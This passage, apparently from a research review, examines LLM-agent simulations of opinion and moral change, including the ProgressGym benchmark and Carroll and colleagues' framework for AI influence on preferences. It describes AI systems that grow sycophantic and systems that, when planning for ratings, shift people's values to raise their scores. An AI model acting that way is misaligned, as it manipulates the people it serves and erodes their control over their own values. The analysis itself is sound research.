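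The populations ended up agreeing with the statement under discussion, whether their opinions started evenly spread or split between the two extremes. This happened both when the statement claimed that the ship is the same and when it claimed that the ship is different. In a third setting, 101 agents strongly disagreed at the start and the other 39 disagreed less strongly. Mistral agents still moved towards agreement, while Llama agents continued to disagree.

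A simulation of moral change could go wrong in the same way. If agents debated the statement that caging hens is wrong, support might rise steadily and look like moral progress. But if the same agents had debated the statement that cages are acceptable, support for that might have risen just as steadily. Running the simulation with both wordings would show whether this was happening, with little extra effort.

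The preprint attributed the agents' convergence to agreeableness and sycophancy. The published version, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (Cau and Pansanella, 2025), gives a narrower explanation. Agents accept an opinion more readily if it agrees with the statement they are discussing, rather than yielding indiscriminately.

Whether a simulated population's opinions shift can depend on which language model plays the agents. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) simulated 100 agents, half of whom began by strongly agreeing with a statement and half by strongly disagreeing. They placed the agents in five networks, ranging from contact only with the other side to contact only with one's own. Agents played by Llama 3.2 3B drifted towards agreement in every network except the fully separated one, where opinions fragmented. With Gemma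 3 4B, the split stayed at about 50:50 for all 100 rounds in every network.

Gemma agents began to change their views only when the researchers told each one what its neighbours thought. When agents had that information and only ten agreed at the start, agreement became the most common view among Llama agents in four of the five networks, while the agreeing minority among Gemma agents grew substantially in only one. The Llama result depended on which model played the public and what the prompt included, though a reader could easily mistake it for a reform movement winning over a hostile majority.

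### A pull that the researchers did not put in

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, measured this kind of tendency by fitting equations to simulated discussions. Groups of 30 agents posted about climate change, vaccines or gun control, and a separate program scored each post from −1 (against) to +1 (for). The most useful equations had this form:

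next opinion = λ₁ × own opinion + λ₂ × neighbours' average + λ₃ × starting opinion + λ₄ × b

The four weights add up to 1. The last term pulls every agent towards the same opinion, b, regardless of its starting opinion or which agents it talks to. Including this term reduced the error in predicting average opinion by 81% to 88% for Llama 3.1 and by 56% to 66% for Qwen3. It also helped with Gemma 3, except on climate change. The weight on the starting opinion never exceeded 0.04, although the prompts repeatedly stated it.

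The pull can be strong, as the fitted values for Llama 3.1 on gun control show. The value of b is 0.85, and the weights are 0.669 for the agent's own current opinion, 0.004 for its neighbours' opinions, 0.038 for its starting opinion and 0.289 for b. By these equations (the calculation is not in the paper), a population that starts unanimously at −1 settles at 0.63, and one that starts unanimously at +1 settles at 0.87. Each step removes about a third of the remaining distance to the final opinion, so most of the change happens within six steps.

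In Tomašev and colleagues' model, the developer's fixed principles exert a similar pull through the assistant. Here the pull comes from the simulated people themselves, so it would continue with the assistant switched off. It could also hide an assistant's influence, because a population that has already settled near b has little room to move further toward it, and an assistant pushing the other way would seem weaker than it is.

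Probine and colleagues caution that b may partly reflect the prompts and the scoring program. The size of the pull also varies. On gun control, neighbours' opinions influenced Gemma agents more than twice as much as the shared opinion did. On a deliberately neutral topic, *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) found that classical opinion models described the agents well without a term for this pull. Moral questions are rarely neutral, and developers train models to handle many of them in particular ways, so the pull is probably a bigger problem for simulations of moral change than for most others.

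### What agents do when nobody talks to them

The most direct way to separate opinion changes that come from the model itself from those caused by social influence is to run the agents without conversation. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, did this with ten agents on the topic of subsidies for electric vehicles. In each of the 20 rounds of the main runs, agents wrote statements, read everyone else's and answered six survey questions. In the control runs, they answered the same questions and saw their own past answers, but neither wrote nor read statements.

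The table shows the standard deviation of opinions on a scale from −1 to +1. Every population started at 0.47.

| Model playing the agents | After 20 rounds with discussion | After 20 rounds without | Effect of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 | −0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | about 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | about 0.27 | +0.09 |

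All four populations became less divided during the discussion, but control runs in which agents answered alone show that the discussion was not always the cause. Claude Opus 5 agents converged just as much when they answered alone. Claude Sonnet 5 agents converged more when they answered alone, so the discussion helped to keep them apart. GPT-4.1 agents drifted apart on their own, so the discussion united them by more than the fall in division measured in the main runs.

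The results differed when the researchers gave agents firmly committed personas on opposite sides. Without discussion, every agent stayed on its assigned side in all five models tested. With discussion, 40% of Claude Opus 5 agents switched sides, while GPT-4.1 agents remained in two separate camps. This drift does come from interaction, but its size depends on the model.

Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues found a similar ordering of the models on a second issue, the four-day week. They recommend that researchers report which model they used, as they would report a sample's demographics, and vary it where possible. Their study ran only three to five repetitions per setting. It also covered only two issues, both economic, so the ordering might differ for moral questions.

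### Stable values, but the wrong ones

A simulation can also fail before anyone's values have time to change. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, based 1,238 personas on respondents to the World Values Survey, which asks people in dozens of countries about their beliefs. They placed each persona on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression. Each persona held about six conversations, on topics such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age, and kept a summary of each one in memory. Another language model judged which values the personas expressed.

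| Result under strict scoring | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed their assigned values in the first two conversations | 44.2% | 44.6% | 32.1% |
| Drifted from those early values later | 1.9% | 3.9% | 6.4% |

The personas' values rarely drifted, and Atif and colleagues note that real people's values are fairly stable too, but most of these personas were stable at values they were never meant to have. In the survey, 10.3% of the sample fell in the traditional and survival-oriented group. By the end, the judge placed 18.4% of GPT-4o's personas, 37.2% of Gemini's and 39.2% of Gemma's in that group. The share with moderate positions on both scales fell from 19.8% to 13.0% for GPT-4o, 7.7% for Gemini and 6.6% for Gemma.

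Much of the difference between the population's assigned and final values was there from the first conversations. A researcher who compared only those two sets of values might wrongly conclude that repeated conversation had made the population more traditional. The exact percentages depend on the judging model, which could itself misread moderate people.

Giving personas more detail made them less accurate. In a test with 82 personas, removing country, religion, occupation and other demographic details, so that only the assigned values remained, raised accuracy to 71% for GPT-4o and 68% for Gemini, but only to 39% for Gemma. The models seem to have inferred values from details such as religion and followed those instead of the values in the prompt. Personas told to be persuasive were also less accurate, perhaps because the models then used whatever argument sounded best.

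### Why simulated people change too easily or too much alike

Training probably explains part of this. Human raters often reward agreeable answers, so a chat model may give in sooner than the person it plays. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) cites work by Hong and colleagues in which alignment training increased sycophancy over long conversations, although larger models showed less of it. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), a study with 266 participants, people's opinions shifted slightly during discussions with a chatbot, while the chatbot's changed much more. The chatbot was not playing a person, but if the same model played a citizen in a simulation, that citizen would probably be too easy to persuade.

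The quality of an argument may have little effect on whether it persuades a language model agent. Llama agents in the 2025 ship debates accepted most of what they heard, and fallacious arguments persuaded them about three-quarters of the time in the evenly spread runs. Such agents can show that a view spreads, but they are poor evidence about whether it spreads because of good reasons, as moral progress in Buchanan and Powell's demanding sense requires.

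Sycophancy and a fixed bias need different corrections, and researchers can tell them apart by varying the other speaker. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* tests a model with a neutral, an agreeing and a disagreeing user. If the model's verdict stays the same, it has a bias of its own, and if the verdict follows the user, it is sycophantic. *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction for pairs of agents and finds that further training can shift the opinion they converge on.

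A second cause is that one model usually simulates everyone. The errors of a thousand independent people partly cancel out, but a thousand agents running on the same model share its bias, so adding more agents does not remove it. The agents may also repeat the same arguments. When Mistral simulated a population split between two extremes, just over a fifth of the persuasive statements were distinct.

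A simulated society can reach consensus simply because its personas differ too little. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, ran 991 simulated societies of 100 agents and varied how much their personalities differed. Societies with similar personalities had a narrower range of opinions, and their members had less contact across the divisions that remained. If a simulation starts with too little variety, a researcher might blame an AI system for a loss of diversity that was partly there before the system was switched on. Personas can lack variety in some respects but not others. In the World Values Survey study, GPT-4o's personas sounded more alike than people in a comparable set of human conversations, but what they talked about varied more.

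Present-day values can also affect how a model plays a persona from another time or place. Atif and colleagues cite several studies in which models leaned towards Western, educated and liberal views even when given other personas. In their own simulations, populations moved towards traditional and survival values instead, so a researcher cannot simply subtract a known liberal bias. Historical personas add the problem of hindsight. A model playing a voter from 1850 was trained on text that describes how the campaign against slavery ended, so its simulated voter may accept the winning arguments more readily than a real one would have.

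### Models that have read nothing recent

One way to remove hindsight is to train a model from scratch on text from before a cut-off date. Several groups released such models in 2026. According to Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026), talkie-1930 was the largest when it was released in April. It has 13 billion parameters, and its makers report in talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* that they trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English from before 1931. Other models cover Polish from before 1918 and Classical Chinese with a cut-off in 1840. ProgressGym's historical models, by contrast, were made by further training an existing model.

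Evaluations suggest that the cut-offs have real effects. *Introducing talkie* compares talkie with a model of the same design trained on modern web text. The modern model did better on knowledge tests, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures how well its model, TypewriterLM, predicts text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. The basic version scores 1.24 on text from before 1913 and 1.60 on later text, an increase of 30%. For talkie, the increase at its own cut-off is 41%.

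These models also reproduce attitudes that a modern assistant might soften. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes how two of the Polish models continued a period phrase about "the Jewish question". The smaller one produced a stock antisemitic figure of the time, and the larger one imitated a demographic study and invented contradictory statistics. Reproducing such attitudes is useful for research because a simulation of how prejudice declines has to start with people who hold the prejudice. However, the invented statistics show that the model is imitating a kind of text.

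Modern values can still enter a model through the later stages of training. talkie's makers tuned its chat version on old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, but then trained it further on an AI judge's ratings. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) used a language model to sort books by date for its Chinese model, so a misdated book could also have introduced later ideas.

A clean cut-off would not make the model a fair sample of the past. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that surviving texts over-represent people who were literate and well connected to institutions, and that archiving and digitisation can add to the bias. If the people with most to gain from a moral change seldom got into print, the model will under-represent them. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, warns that compressing many documents into one model may also blur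 the differences between their authors. The training data for talkie, which has a 1930 cut-off, mixes texts from that year with much older ones, so the model's average opinion may lag behind what people thought in 1930.

The deeper limitation is that nobody from the period ever used an AI system. Old texts show what people believed, and a series of models trained on text up to different dates could show how published opinion moved. But if a simulated reader from 1913 changes her mind after talking to an assistant, the size of the change depends on how the model reacts to a prompt, and there is no record of real reactions to check it against.

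### Testing simulations against real records

For now, researchers can at least compare simulated people with real ones over time. *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that builds simulated populations from surveys and social media profiles and gives the simulated people only the news and statistics available at each date. A researcher can split a run into two branches with the same history and change one thing in the second.

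The test closest to moral change uses Twitter discussions of MeToo, abortion rights and Black Lives Matter. For each movement, researchers simulated 300 influential users with a language model and 700 others with simple opinion equations. They tuned the equations on one week of real tweets and tested the simulation on another. Opinion in the best mixed populations correlated with real opinion over time at 0.72 for MeToo, 0.76 for abortion rights and 0.61 for Black Lives Matter. The best populations using equations alone reached 0.48, 0.73 and 0.45. The language model therefore helped a good deal for MeToo and Black Lives Matter, but very little for abortion rights.

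The simulated individuals took the same stance as their real counterparts 90% to 97% of the time, but this is weak evidence that language models can stand in for people. The F1 score, which drops when a system misses the less common stances, was only 0.34 to 0.37. If that score weights the three possible stances equally, as is common, a program that assigned everyone in the MeToo data the majority stance would score about 0.33 with the same accuracy. The simulation may be reproducing the majority stance without identifying who dissented, which a model of moral change needs to do.

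The platform's economic tests cover longer periods. In one, 5,000 simulated households, scaled up to represent 250,000, answered consumer confidence surveys for 75 months, and their answers correlated at 0.96 with the official US index. However, the forecast also uses the previous month's official value, and removing that value nearly doubled the error in a separate test. Only three months fall after the model's stated knowledge cutoff. In those months, the simulation had an average error of 2.7 points, compared with 3.5 for the next best method.

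In a harder test, a panel of 300 simulated manufacturers predicted an index of manufacturing activity for 32 months after the cut-off. Its average error was 0.892 points, compared with 0.894 for assuming no change. It predicted the direction of change correctly 59% of the time, compared with 52% for market forecasts, a difference of about two of the 32 months.

None of this tests how people's values respond to AI. The "co-evolution" in the platform's description is between researchers and the AI tools that help them run studies. Zhang and colleagues caution that a comparison between two simulated branches holds only under the model's assumptions, and that claims about real causes need outside evidence.

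### Checks a reader should expect

A study of the feedback loop should include a run in which the agents talk to one another without AI influence, and preferably another in which they only answer the survey. A third run, in which an assistant gives advice but never learns from the agents, would separate the effects of the loop from those of ordinary persuasion. Qiu and colleagues' simulation with GPT-4.1-Nano included none of these runs.

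The study should also repeat its main result with several base models, ideally from different developers, and use different models for the simulated people and the assistant. Otherwise the people and the assistant may agree because they share a bias. Before the first round, the researchers should check that the agents express the values assigned to them. Bin Tareaf also had every society discuss a neutral filler topic, which showed that one apparent disagreement between models came from how they answered questions rather than from what had happened in the societies.

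Finally, the researchers should test the forecast against real data that follow the same people over time, collected after the model's knowledge cut-off and not used to make the forecast. The simulation should predict these data more accurately than assuming that nobody changes, and it should predict both the average change and who changes. The persuasion experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues offer an easier first test. Simulated people's views should shift about as much as the real participants' views did after one conversation, and most of that shift should fade over the following months.

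## What does the ProgressGym benchmark test, and what did it find?

ProgressGym tests AI systems using history, the longest record of how real people's values have changed. Qiu and colleagues released this benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing methods, in 2024, a year before their lock-in paper. They describe it as the first experimental framework for AI alignment that includes change over time. In one of its three tasks, language models play both the AI system and the people it influences, and recorded history serves as the no-AI baseline. The published results show that researchers can run such a test, but not whether any of the AI systems sped up or slowed down moral change, mainly because Qiu and colleagues report no run without an AI system.

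### A simulated public for each century

The benchmark starts from 38 gigabytes of text dated between 1221 and 2022, almost all in English. The text comes from the Internet Archive, Project Gutenberg, Early English Books Online and the Pile of Law, a collection of legal and official documents that includes letters by the founders of the United States. Going by the document counts and average lengths in the paper, the Pile of Law supplies more than two-thirds of the characters.

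Qiu and colleagues sorted the text by century and further trained Meta's language model Llama 3 on each century's text separately. This gave them human proxy models in two sizes for each of nine centuries, with 8 billion (8B) and 70 billion (70B) parameters. They then taught the proxies to answer questions, using about 3,000 examples that GPT-4 had selected as timeless and free of value judgements.

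Two published answers to a user's question about the relation between God and the king illustrate what the proxies learned. The larger 13th-century proxy calls God the ultimate ruler, to whom the king is accountable, while the 21st-century proxy says the relation varies with culture and religion. But the 13th-century answer also says that people in many monarchies believe God appointed the king, which sounds more like a modern textbook than a medieval person.

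Part of the problem may lie in the texts. Before training, Qiu and colleagues used Mistral-7B, a small modern model, to clean them up, instructing it to translate old English and foreign languages into modern English as faithfully as possible. They chose it because of their budget and judged its work decent. The translation could still have replaced some old ideas with modern ones, which the proxies would then have learned.

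Another difficulty is that a text's date doesn't always match when its words were written. One sample, dated 1269, is an English edition of *The Lady Poverty* with a transcriber's note about italics. Another, dated 1831, is an abridgement of a book by Lord Kames, who died in 1782, and it quotes Shakespeare at length. A 19th-century proxy trained on it is therefore partly trained on 18th- and 16th-century writing. Qiu and colleagues also warn that changes in the mix of sources over time could bias the results. If one century's text contains more law and less religion than another's, its proxy may seem to have different values only because it was trained on different kinds of documents.

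### Nineteen numbers for a set of values

The benchmark compares two models by reducing each one's values to a vector of 19 numbers. Ten concern moral rules, such as not deceiving people. Five cover the "moral foundations" of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, and four cover worldviews, such as traditional and modern.

The numbers come from 5,104 questions that Qiu and colleagues built from 1,868 questions in existing tests. In one, a student who has missed a graded assignment can accept the situation or invent a family tragedy. The benchmark words each question in several ways, averages the probability that the model picks a given answer, and adds the result to the number for that topic. GPT-4 removed questions that required knowledge of a particular period, so the same questions can be used for every century. However, this favours general questions about lying or loyalty over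 specific disputes, such as those about slavery, where moral change was most dramatic.

The similarity of two models is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is 1 when the 19 numbers are in the same proportions. The three tasks use it in different ways:

- In the follow task, the AI system should match the values of the current century.
- In the predict task, it should match the values of later centuries, which it has not seen.
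- In the co-evolve task, it influences simulated people, and the score depends on how close those people come to the values of later centuries.

### One round of the co-evolve task

The simulated people start out as the proxy for the earliest century. So does the AI system, according to PKU-Alignment's *Examinee*, part of the documentation from the Peking University group behind the benchmark. Each round then represents a century and has four steps:

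1. The AI system learns from a simulated public's answers to moral questions.
2. The benchmark fine-tunes the simulated people (trains them a little further) on answers from the next century's proxy. This stands for the moral change that happened in history.
3. It fine-tunes them again on the AI system's answers, which stands for the AI's influence.
4. It measures how similar the people's values now are to those of the various centuries, and adds the result to the score.

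The score rewards being ahead of one's time. Suppose there were only three centuries, A, B and C, with a similarity of 0.9 between neighbouring centuries and 0.8 between A and C. The first round adds one term to the score for each century. Each term is the people's highest similarity to that century or any later one. The second round adds terms for B and C only, and the third adds one for C, so the maximum score is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.

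| Simulated people | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never change from A | 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.8 | 0.9 + 0.8 | 0.8 | 5.2 |
| Keep pace with history | 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.8 | 1.0 + 0.9 | 1.0 | 5.6 |
| Adopt C's values at once | 1.0 + 1.0 + 1.0 | 1.0 + 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |

With nine centuries, the same rule gives a maximum of 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45, the figure that Qiu and colleagues state. (Their printed formula counts every century in every round, which would raise the maximum to 81 over nine rounds. The three populations in the example would finish in the same order.)

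People who reproduce history exactly score below the maximum, because reaching it requires adopting the final century's values immediately. In this example, people who never change still get 87% of the maximum, so a high score does not by itself show that their values changed.

### Following values or forecasting them

Qiu and colleagues tested two approaches to keeping an AI system up to date. Lifelong alignment retrains it in each century on that century's preferences. Extrapolative alignment forecasts a later century's preferences and trains the system on the forecast, much like the forecasting assistant in the equation model.

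The forecast treats each moral question separately. Suppose a century scores +1 if its public preferred the answer that caging hens is wrong and −1 if it preferred the opposite, and the last three centuries scored −1, −1 and +1.

- First-order extrapolation continues the straight line through the last two values. The preference rose by 2, so the forecast for the next century is +3.
- Second-order extrapolation continues the curve through all three. The changes were 0 and 2, so the next change should be 4, and the forecast is +5.

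A forecast of +3 means a stronger preference than +1, so the algorithm includes the comparison three times in the training data instead of once. It includes each comparison at most five times. The second-order version in the experiments looked two centuries ahead, where the forecast in this example would be +11, so the comparison would be included five times.

The paper is inconsistent about these definitions. A theorem in its appendix matches the description above, but the equation that defines the forecasts makes each one an order lower. By that equation, second-order extrapolation follows a straight line, and first-order extrapolation repeats the current preference, which makes it the same as lifelong alignment.

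Qiu and colleagues combined both approaches with two training methods, RLHF and direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model on people's comparisons without building a separate reward model.

### Four scores and two failures

The table shows the co-evolve scores, out of 45.

| Algorithm | With RLHF | With DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | 38.6 | 36.7 |
| First-order extrapolation | failed | 36.5 |
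| Second-order extrapolation | failed | 39.0 |

In the two failed runs, repeated training destroyed a model's ability to follow instructions, so it could no longer answer the benchmark's questions. All the runs used 8B models because computing resources were limited. PKU-Alignment's *Quickstart* lists the existing 70B proxies as an option for both the AI system and the simulated people.

Second-order extrapolation had the highest score, but this is weak evidence that forecasting moral change helps people make moral progress. Lifelong alignment with RLHF came within 0.3 points of it, in a total range of 2.4 points, and Qiu and colleagues report a single score for each combination, without error bars. If first-order extrapolation was in fact the same method as lifelong alignment, the 0.1-point gap between their DPO scores would be a rough measure of chance variation, but one pair of runs is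 too little to rely on.

The missing run without AI matters more. It would have been easy to define by leaving out the third step, so that only history moved the simulated people. If they had scored 40 in that run, all four AI systems would have held them back. If they had scored 36, all four would have moved them closer to later values, and at 37.5, two would have helped and two would have hindered. The published scores are compatible with all three cases. The software has a place for a reference score, according to PKU-Alignment's *Judge*, but the leaderboard doesn't use it, to prevent manipulation.

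The other two tasks give little evidence that forecasting helps. Lifelong alignment with DPO, which makes no forecasts, had the best score on the predict task, 31.7. It also had the best score on the follow task, 7.0 out of 8. Qiu and colleagues ran each algorithm in two versions, one that built on the previous century's AI system and one that started afresh. In all six of the resulting DPO combinations, the predict score was between 4.50 and 4.57 times the follow score. A test of foresight should sometimes give different scores to algorithms that follow equally well, and the predict task hardly did.

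Qiu and colleagues call the results "merely exploratory and far from conclusive" and use them to propose hypotheses for later work. One is that DPO suits this kind of training better than RLHF, because a reward model can introduce its own biases. DPO did better in 13 of 15 comparisons, but two of those wins came from RLHF runs failing in the co-evolve task. In the only co-evolve comparison where both methods finished, RLHF scored higher.

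The results also don't test the worry that motivated the benchmark. Qiu's funding proposal, *Moral Progress in AI to Prevent Premature Value Lock-in*, warned that current alignment techniques could lead to value lock-in by default, even when developers apply RLHF repeatedly. Lifelong RLHF, which applies RLHF in this way, had the second-highest score, but this doesn't refute the warning because a population that never changes can also score well.

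### Does the AI system learn from the people it has influenced?

In a feedback loop, the AI system and people influence each other, but the paper's printed pseudocode includes only the AI's influence on people. In the first step, the AI system learns from the historical proxy for the current century, which no AI system has ever influenced. A separate model simulates the people whom the AI influences, and its answers never reach the AI system. If the benchmark worked this way, the AI could push people in some direction, but it could not learn from the views it had influenced and amplify them, as the AI does in the lock-in model.

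In the paper's formal definition, by contrast, the AI system observes people's current values, which in the co-evolve task reflect its own earlier influence. The released software's documentation supports this version. The historical proxy answers the AI system's questions by default, but PKU-Alignment describes the co-evolve task as replacing it with "the simulated model". The released code therefore probably does let the AI system's influence on people affect what it later observes. It is unclear whether the published scores came from that code or from the procedure in the pseudocode.

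Qiu and colleagues argue that extrapolation prevents lock-in because the AI system acts on predictions of what people's values would have been without its intervention. That is true only if the system learns from history it has not influenced. In a closed loop, the past preferences it extrapolates already include its own influence.

Each round of the simulation stands for a century, so the AI system learns from people only about once every hundred years, and even a closed feedback loop would run that slowly. By comparison, OpenAI updated GPT-4o about every ten weeks. The simulation therefore leaves out any effect that builds up over many quick updates.

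The simulation's design also determines how strongly the AI influences people. The released code has a setting for how many passes the people's model makes through another model's answers, and more passes presumably mean more influence. Qiu and colleagues say they wanted the simplest possible simulation and did not calibrate this influence against experiments on persuasion. The order of the steps also matters, because the simulated people learn the AI's answers last before the benchmark scores them, and fine-tuning often weakens what a model learned just before it. The score may therefore reflect the AI system's own values more than those of a public that has weighed its advice against experience.

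### Do the nine publics differ enough?

The test can detect moral change only if the proxies for different centuries have different values. In the first set of proxies, those for centuries further apart mostly had less similar worldviews, but all nine were very similar on the moral foundations. Qiu and colleagues suggest that basic morality may have been fairly stable throughout history. The proxies may also have kept much of the morality that Llama 3 had learned from modern text, and the similarity scores alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

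The texts themselves do seem to contain trends. In a separate analysis, GPT-4 rated a sample of passages on five themes, and a statistical model extended the ratings to the rest. Ratings for religion peaked in the 16th century, the time of the Reformation, and fell sharply after the 17th. But for the 19th and 21st centuries, the statistical model's religion ratings were less accurate than giving every passage the average rating, so the later part of this trend is unreliable.

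Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their proxies reflect historical trends only to a limited extent, and they later trained a second set. One of these, *ProgressGym-HistLlama3-8B-C019-pretrain*, covers the 19th century. Its model card reports a prediction error on text held back from training of 2.42 after 200 steps, 2.32 after 1,000 and 2.34 after 4,000. The last three of its four passes through the data therefore did not make it any better at predicting new text from the period. These results give little sign that longer training on the same text would help, and even a lower error would not prove that a proxy had absorbed the century's values.

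The similarity measure makes small differences even harder to see. Every number in a value vector is a sum of probabilities, so none can be negative, and two such vectors always point in broadly the same direction. If all 19 numbers for every century and every simulated public were random draws between 0 and 1, the average similarity would be about 0.75. Because the score takes the highest similarity in each term, the total would be roughly 36 out of 45. (This calculation is not in the paper.) The four published scores range from 36.5 to 39.0. This doesn't mean they are random, since real vectors have patterns that random ones lack, but a score of 80% or more of the maximum does not by itself show good performance. Only differences between runs are informative.

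### Later is not always better

The co-evolve task scores values by how close they are to those of later centuries, and Qiu and colleagues call this a measure of progress. They describe their approach as strictly value-neutral, with no prior assumption about the direction of progress, and present this as a safeguard against misuse. The approach spares them from listing correct values, but it means that whatever people came to believe later counts as better.

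The task measures moral change in the direction history took, which may not be moral progress. For example, if the 20th century treated farm animals worse than the 19th did, an AI system that kept people holding the 19th-century view would lose points.

Another problem is that the historical record ends in the present. Qiu and colleagues built ProgressGym because they worry that AI systems will entrench today's moral blind spots. Yet the surest way to get a perfect score is to give people present-day values from the first round, and an AI system that moved beyond those values could lose points.

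Llama 3 already had present-day values before its historical training. If repeated fine-tuning weakened the effect of that training and a model drifted back towards those values, its score would rise even though it had learned nothing about how morality changes. A run without an AI system would help to detect this, because the simulated people could drift back in the same way.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge a deeper limit, which is that extrapolation can extend an existing trend but cannot produce new moral concepts, because it forecasts from old answers to fixed questions. Extrapolating from medieval views on the duties of masters, for example, would not obviously lead to the idea of a universal right. New moral concepts seem to have been a main force in past progress. The researchers suggest that AI systems that help with moral philosophy might fill this gap, but ProgressGym does not test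 any such systems.

### What has followed

Qiu and colleagues opened a public leaderboard and invited other researchers to add algorithms and tasks. It doesn't seem to have attracted much activity. The page for PKU-Alignment's *ProgressGym-LeaderBoard* showed a runtime error about seven months after it was created. In May 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, listed 30 March as the date of the last change to the benchmark's code and showed that three people had made their own copies.

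Newer work has taken up parts of the project. *Chronologic* tests whether a model that speaks for the past represents it accurately or caricatures it, which is the most important check for ProgressGym's proxies. In *Time Machine Experiments*, real people from two countries talked either to a model limited to text from before the 1930s or to a contemporary one, but the models did not learn from them. The lock-in paper by Qiu and colleagues returned to the feedback loop between humans and AI, using conversations between agents and no historical proxies. No later benchmark appears to have repeated the co-evolve task, which combines a simulated public, an AI system that learns from it, and real history for comparison.

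## How could a test tell a speed-up, a stall and a distortion apart?

ProgressGym evaluates a changed population by the values of later centuries, which assumes that later values are better. A test could instead use the values people held at the start, the values they hold at the end, or the values they would have held without AI. Researchers have to choose a standard before they measure, because the same change can be a gain by one standard and a loss by another.

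### Whose ratings count?

Carroll and colleagues compare the options in a framework called a dynamic reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a system that acts step by step in a changing world and collects rewards according to one fixed formula. The dynamic version has a separate formula for each state of mind a person might be in. Its parts are:

- S, the possible states of the outside world.
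- Θ, the possible states of the person's mind, including values, beliefs and moods.
- A, the actions open to the AI system.
- T, a rule that gives the probability of each next state of world and mind, given the current ones and the action.
- R_θ, the ratings that a person in state of mind θ gives to every possible event, including events that would happen while they were in another state of mind.

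In one example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can leave her alone, in which case she stays tired, or nudge her to exercise, which energises her. When tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. When energised, she rates a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, and thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired and doesn't want it.

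These numbers are the same as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, so a rule based only on the ratings has to treat the two cases alike. But many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana, while few would want a system to convert Bob.

Carroll and colleagues tested eight such rules, also using a case they adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In that case, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although being one would not make him happy. He hasn't started. An assistant could push him into it, but he would then dislike the life. The table shows what each rule recommends if Bob starts as a non-believer, Diana starts tired, and the system plans at least three steps ahead (except under the rule that considers only the next step).

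| Rule for judging the outcome | Bob and Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings at each moment | Influence | Leave alone |
| Ratings at the end | Influence | Influence until the last step |
| Ratings at the start | Leave alone | Influence |
| Ratings the person would have had without the AI | Leave alone | Influence |
| Ratings at each moment, with no change to the natural path allowed | Leave alone | Leave alone |
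| Current ratings of the next step only | Leave alone | Influence |
| Ratings of one chosen self | Depends on the self | Depends on the self |
| Every possible self must do at least as well as under inaction | Leave alone | Leave alone |

Judging by ratings at each moment resembles how developers train recommenders for engagement. Carroll and colleagues analyze a simple class of cases in which a person has two possible selves and can change from the first to the second but not back. They prove that if the second self can be kept happier on average than the first, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change. Judging by ratings at the end, which resembles some forms of RLHF, gives a system even more freedom to influence people, because the earlier self's objections don't count.

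Judging by the starting values still pushes Derek into a life he will dislike, although it seems safer. It would also keep Bob a believer if he began as one. The two rules that leave all three people alone also leave Diana on the couch. *Constructive Alignment* makes this its main objection to the last rule in the table, which Carroll and colleagues proposed themselves. Under that rule, doing nothing always passes, and in realistic cases it may be the only option that does.

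The numbers arguably leave out what matters, which is that Bob's new beliefs are false and Diana's new energy is good for her. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might separate the cases, but doubt that developers could collect everything relevant. A fuller description would also help less with changes in values than with changes in factual beliefs. If an assistant persuades people that animals matter less than they had thought, there may be no agreed fact that shows whether they are more like Bob or Diana.

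### Choosing for a person who will change

Philosophers have studied the same problem in individual lives. Richard Pettigrew's answer, the Aggregate Utility Solution, is to use a weighted sum of a person's past, present and expected future values. Tomašev and colleagues cite it in arguing against assistants that learn only from old conversations.

The weights are hard to choose. With the ratings above, nudging Diana scores higher than leaving her alone once her energised self has more than about 35% of the weight, a calculation that is not in either paper. The same weight on Bob's believing self would justify converting him. A developer could justify either intervening or leaving the person alone by changing this one weight, and an AI system that chooses which future self comes about also chooses whose ratings count.

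L. A. Paul doubts that people can always make this calculation. Some experiences, such as having a first child, are transformative, meaning that a person cannot know beforehand what they are like and comes out of them with different values. Tomašev and colleagues take this as a reason for an assistant not to anchor people to their present values, since it might steer them away from the experiences through which values often change. But joining a cult can also be transformative, so we can't assume that the later self is a good judge just because the earlier self is a poor one.

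### Judging how the values formed

Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* moves the judgement from the values people end up with to the way they got there. Besides its limits on how far and how fast a system may shift people, the paper asks for four things:

- The system should not increase conflict between a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values.
- The person should endorse the whole course of events when looking back on it.
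- Factual errors that feed into the person's preferences should not grow.
- When the system is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

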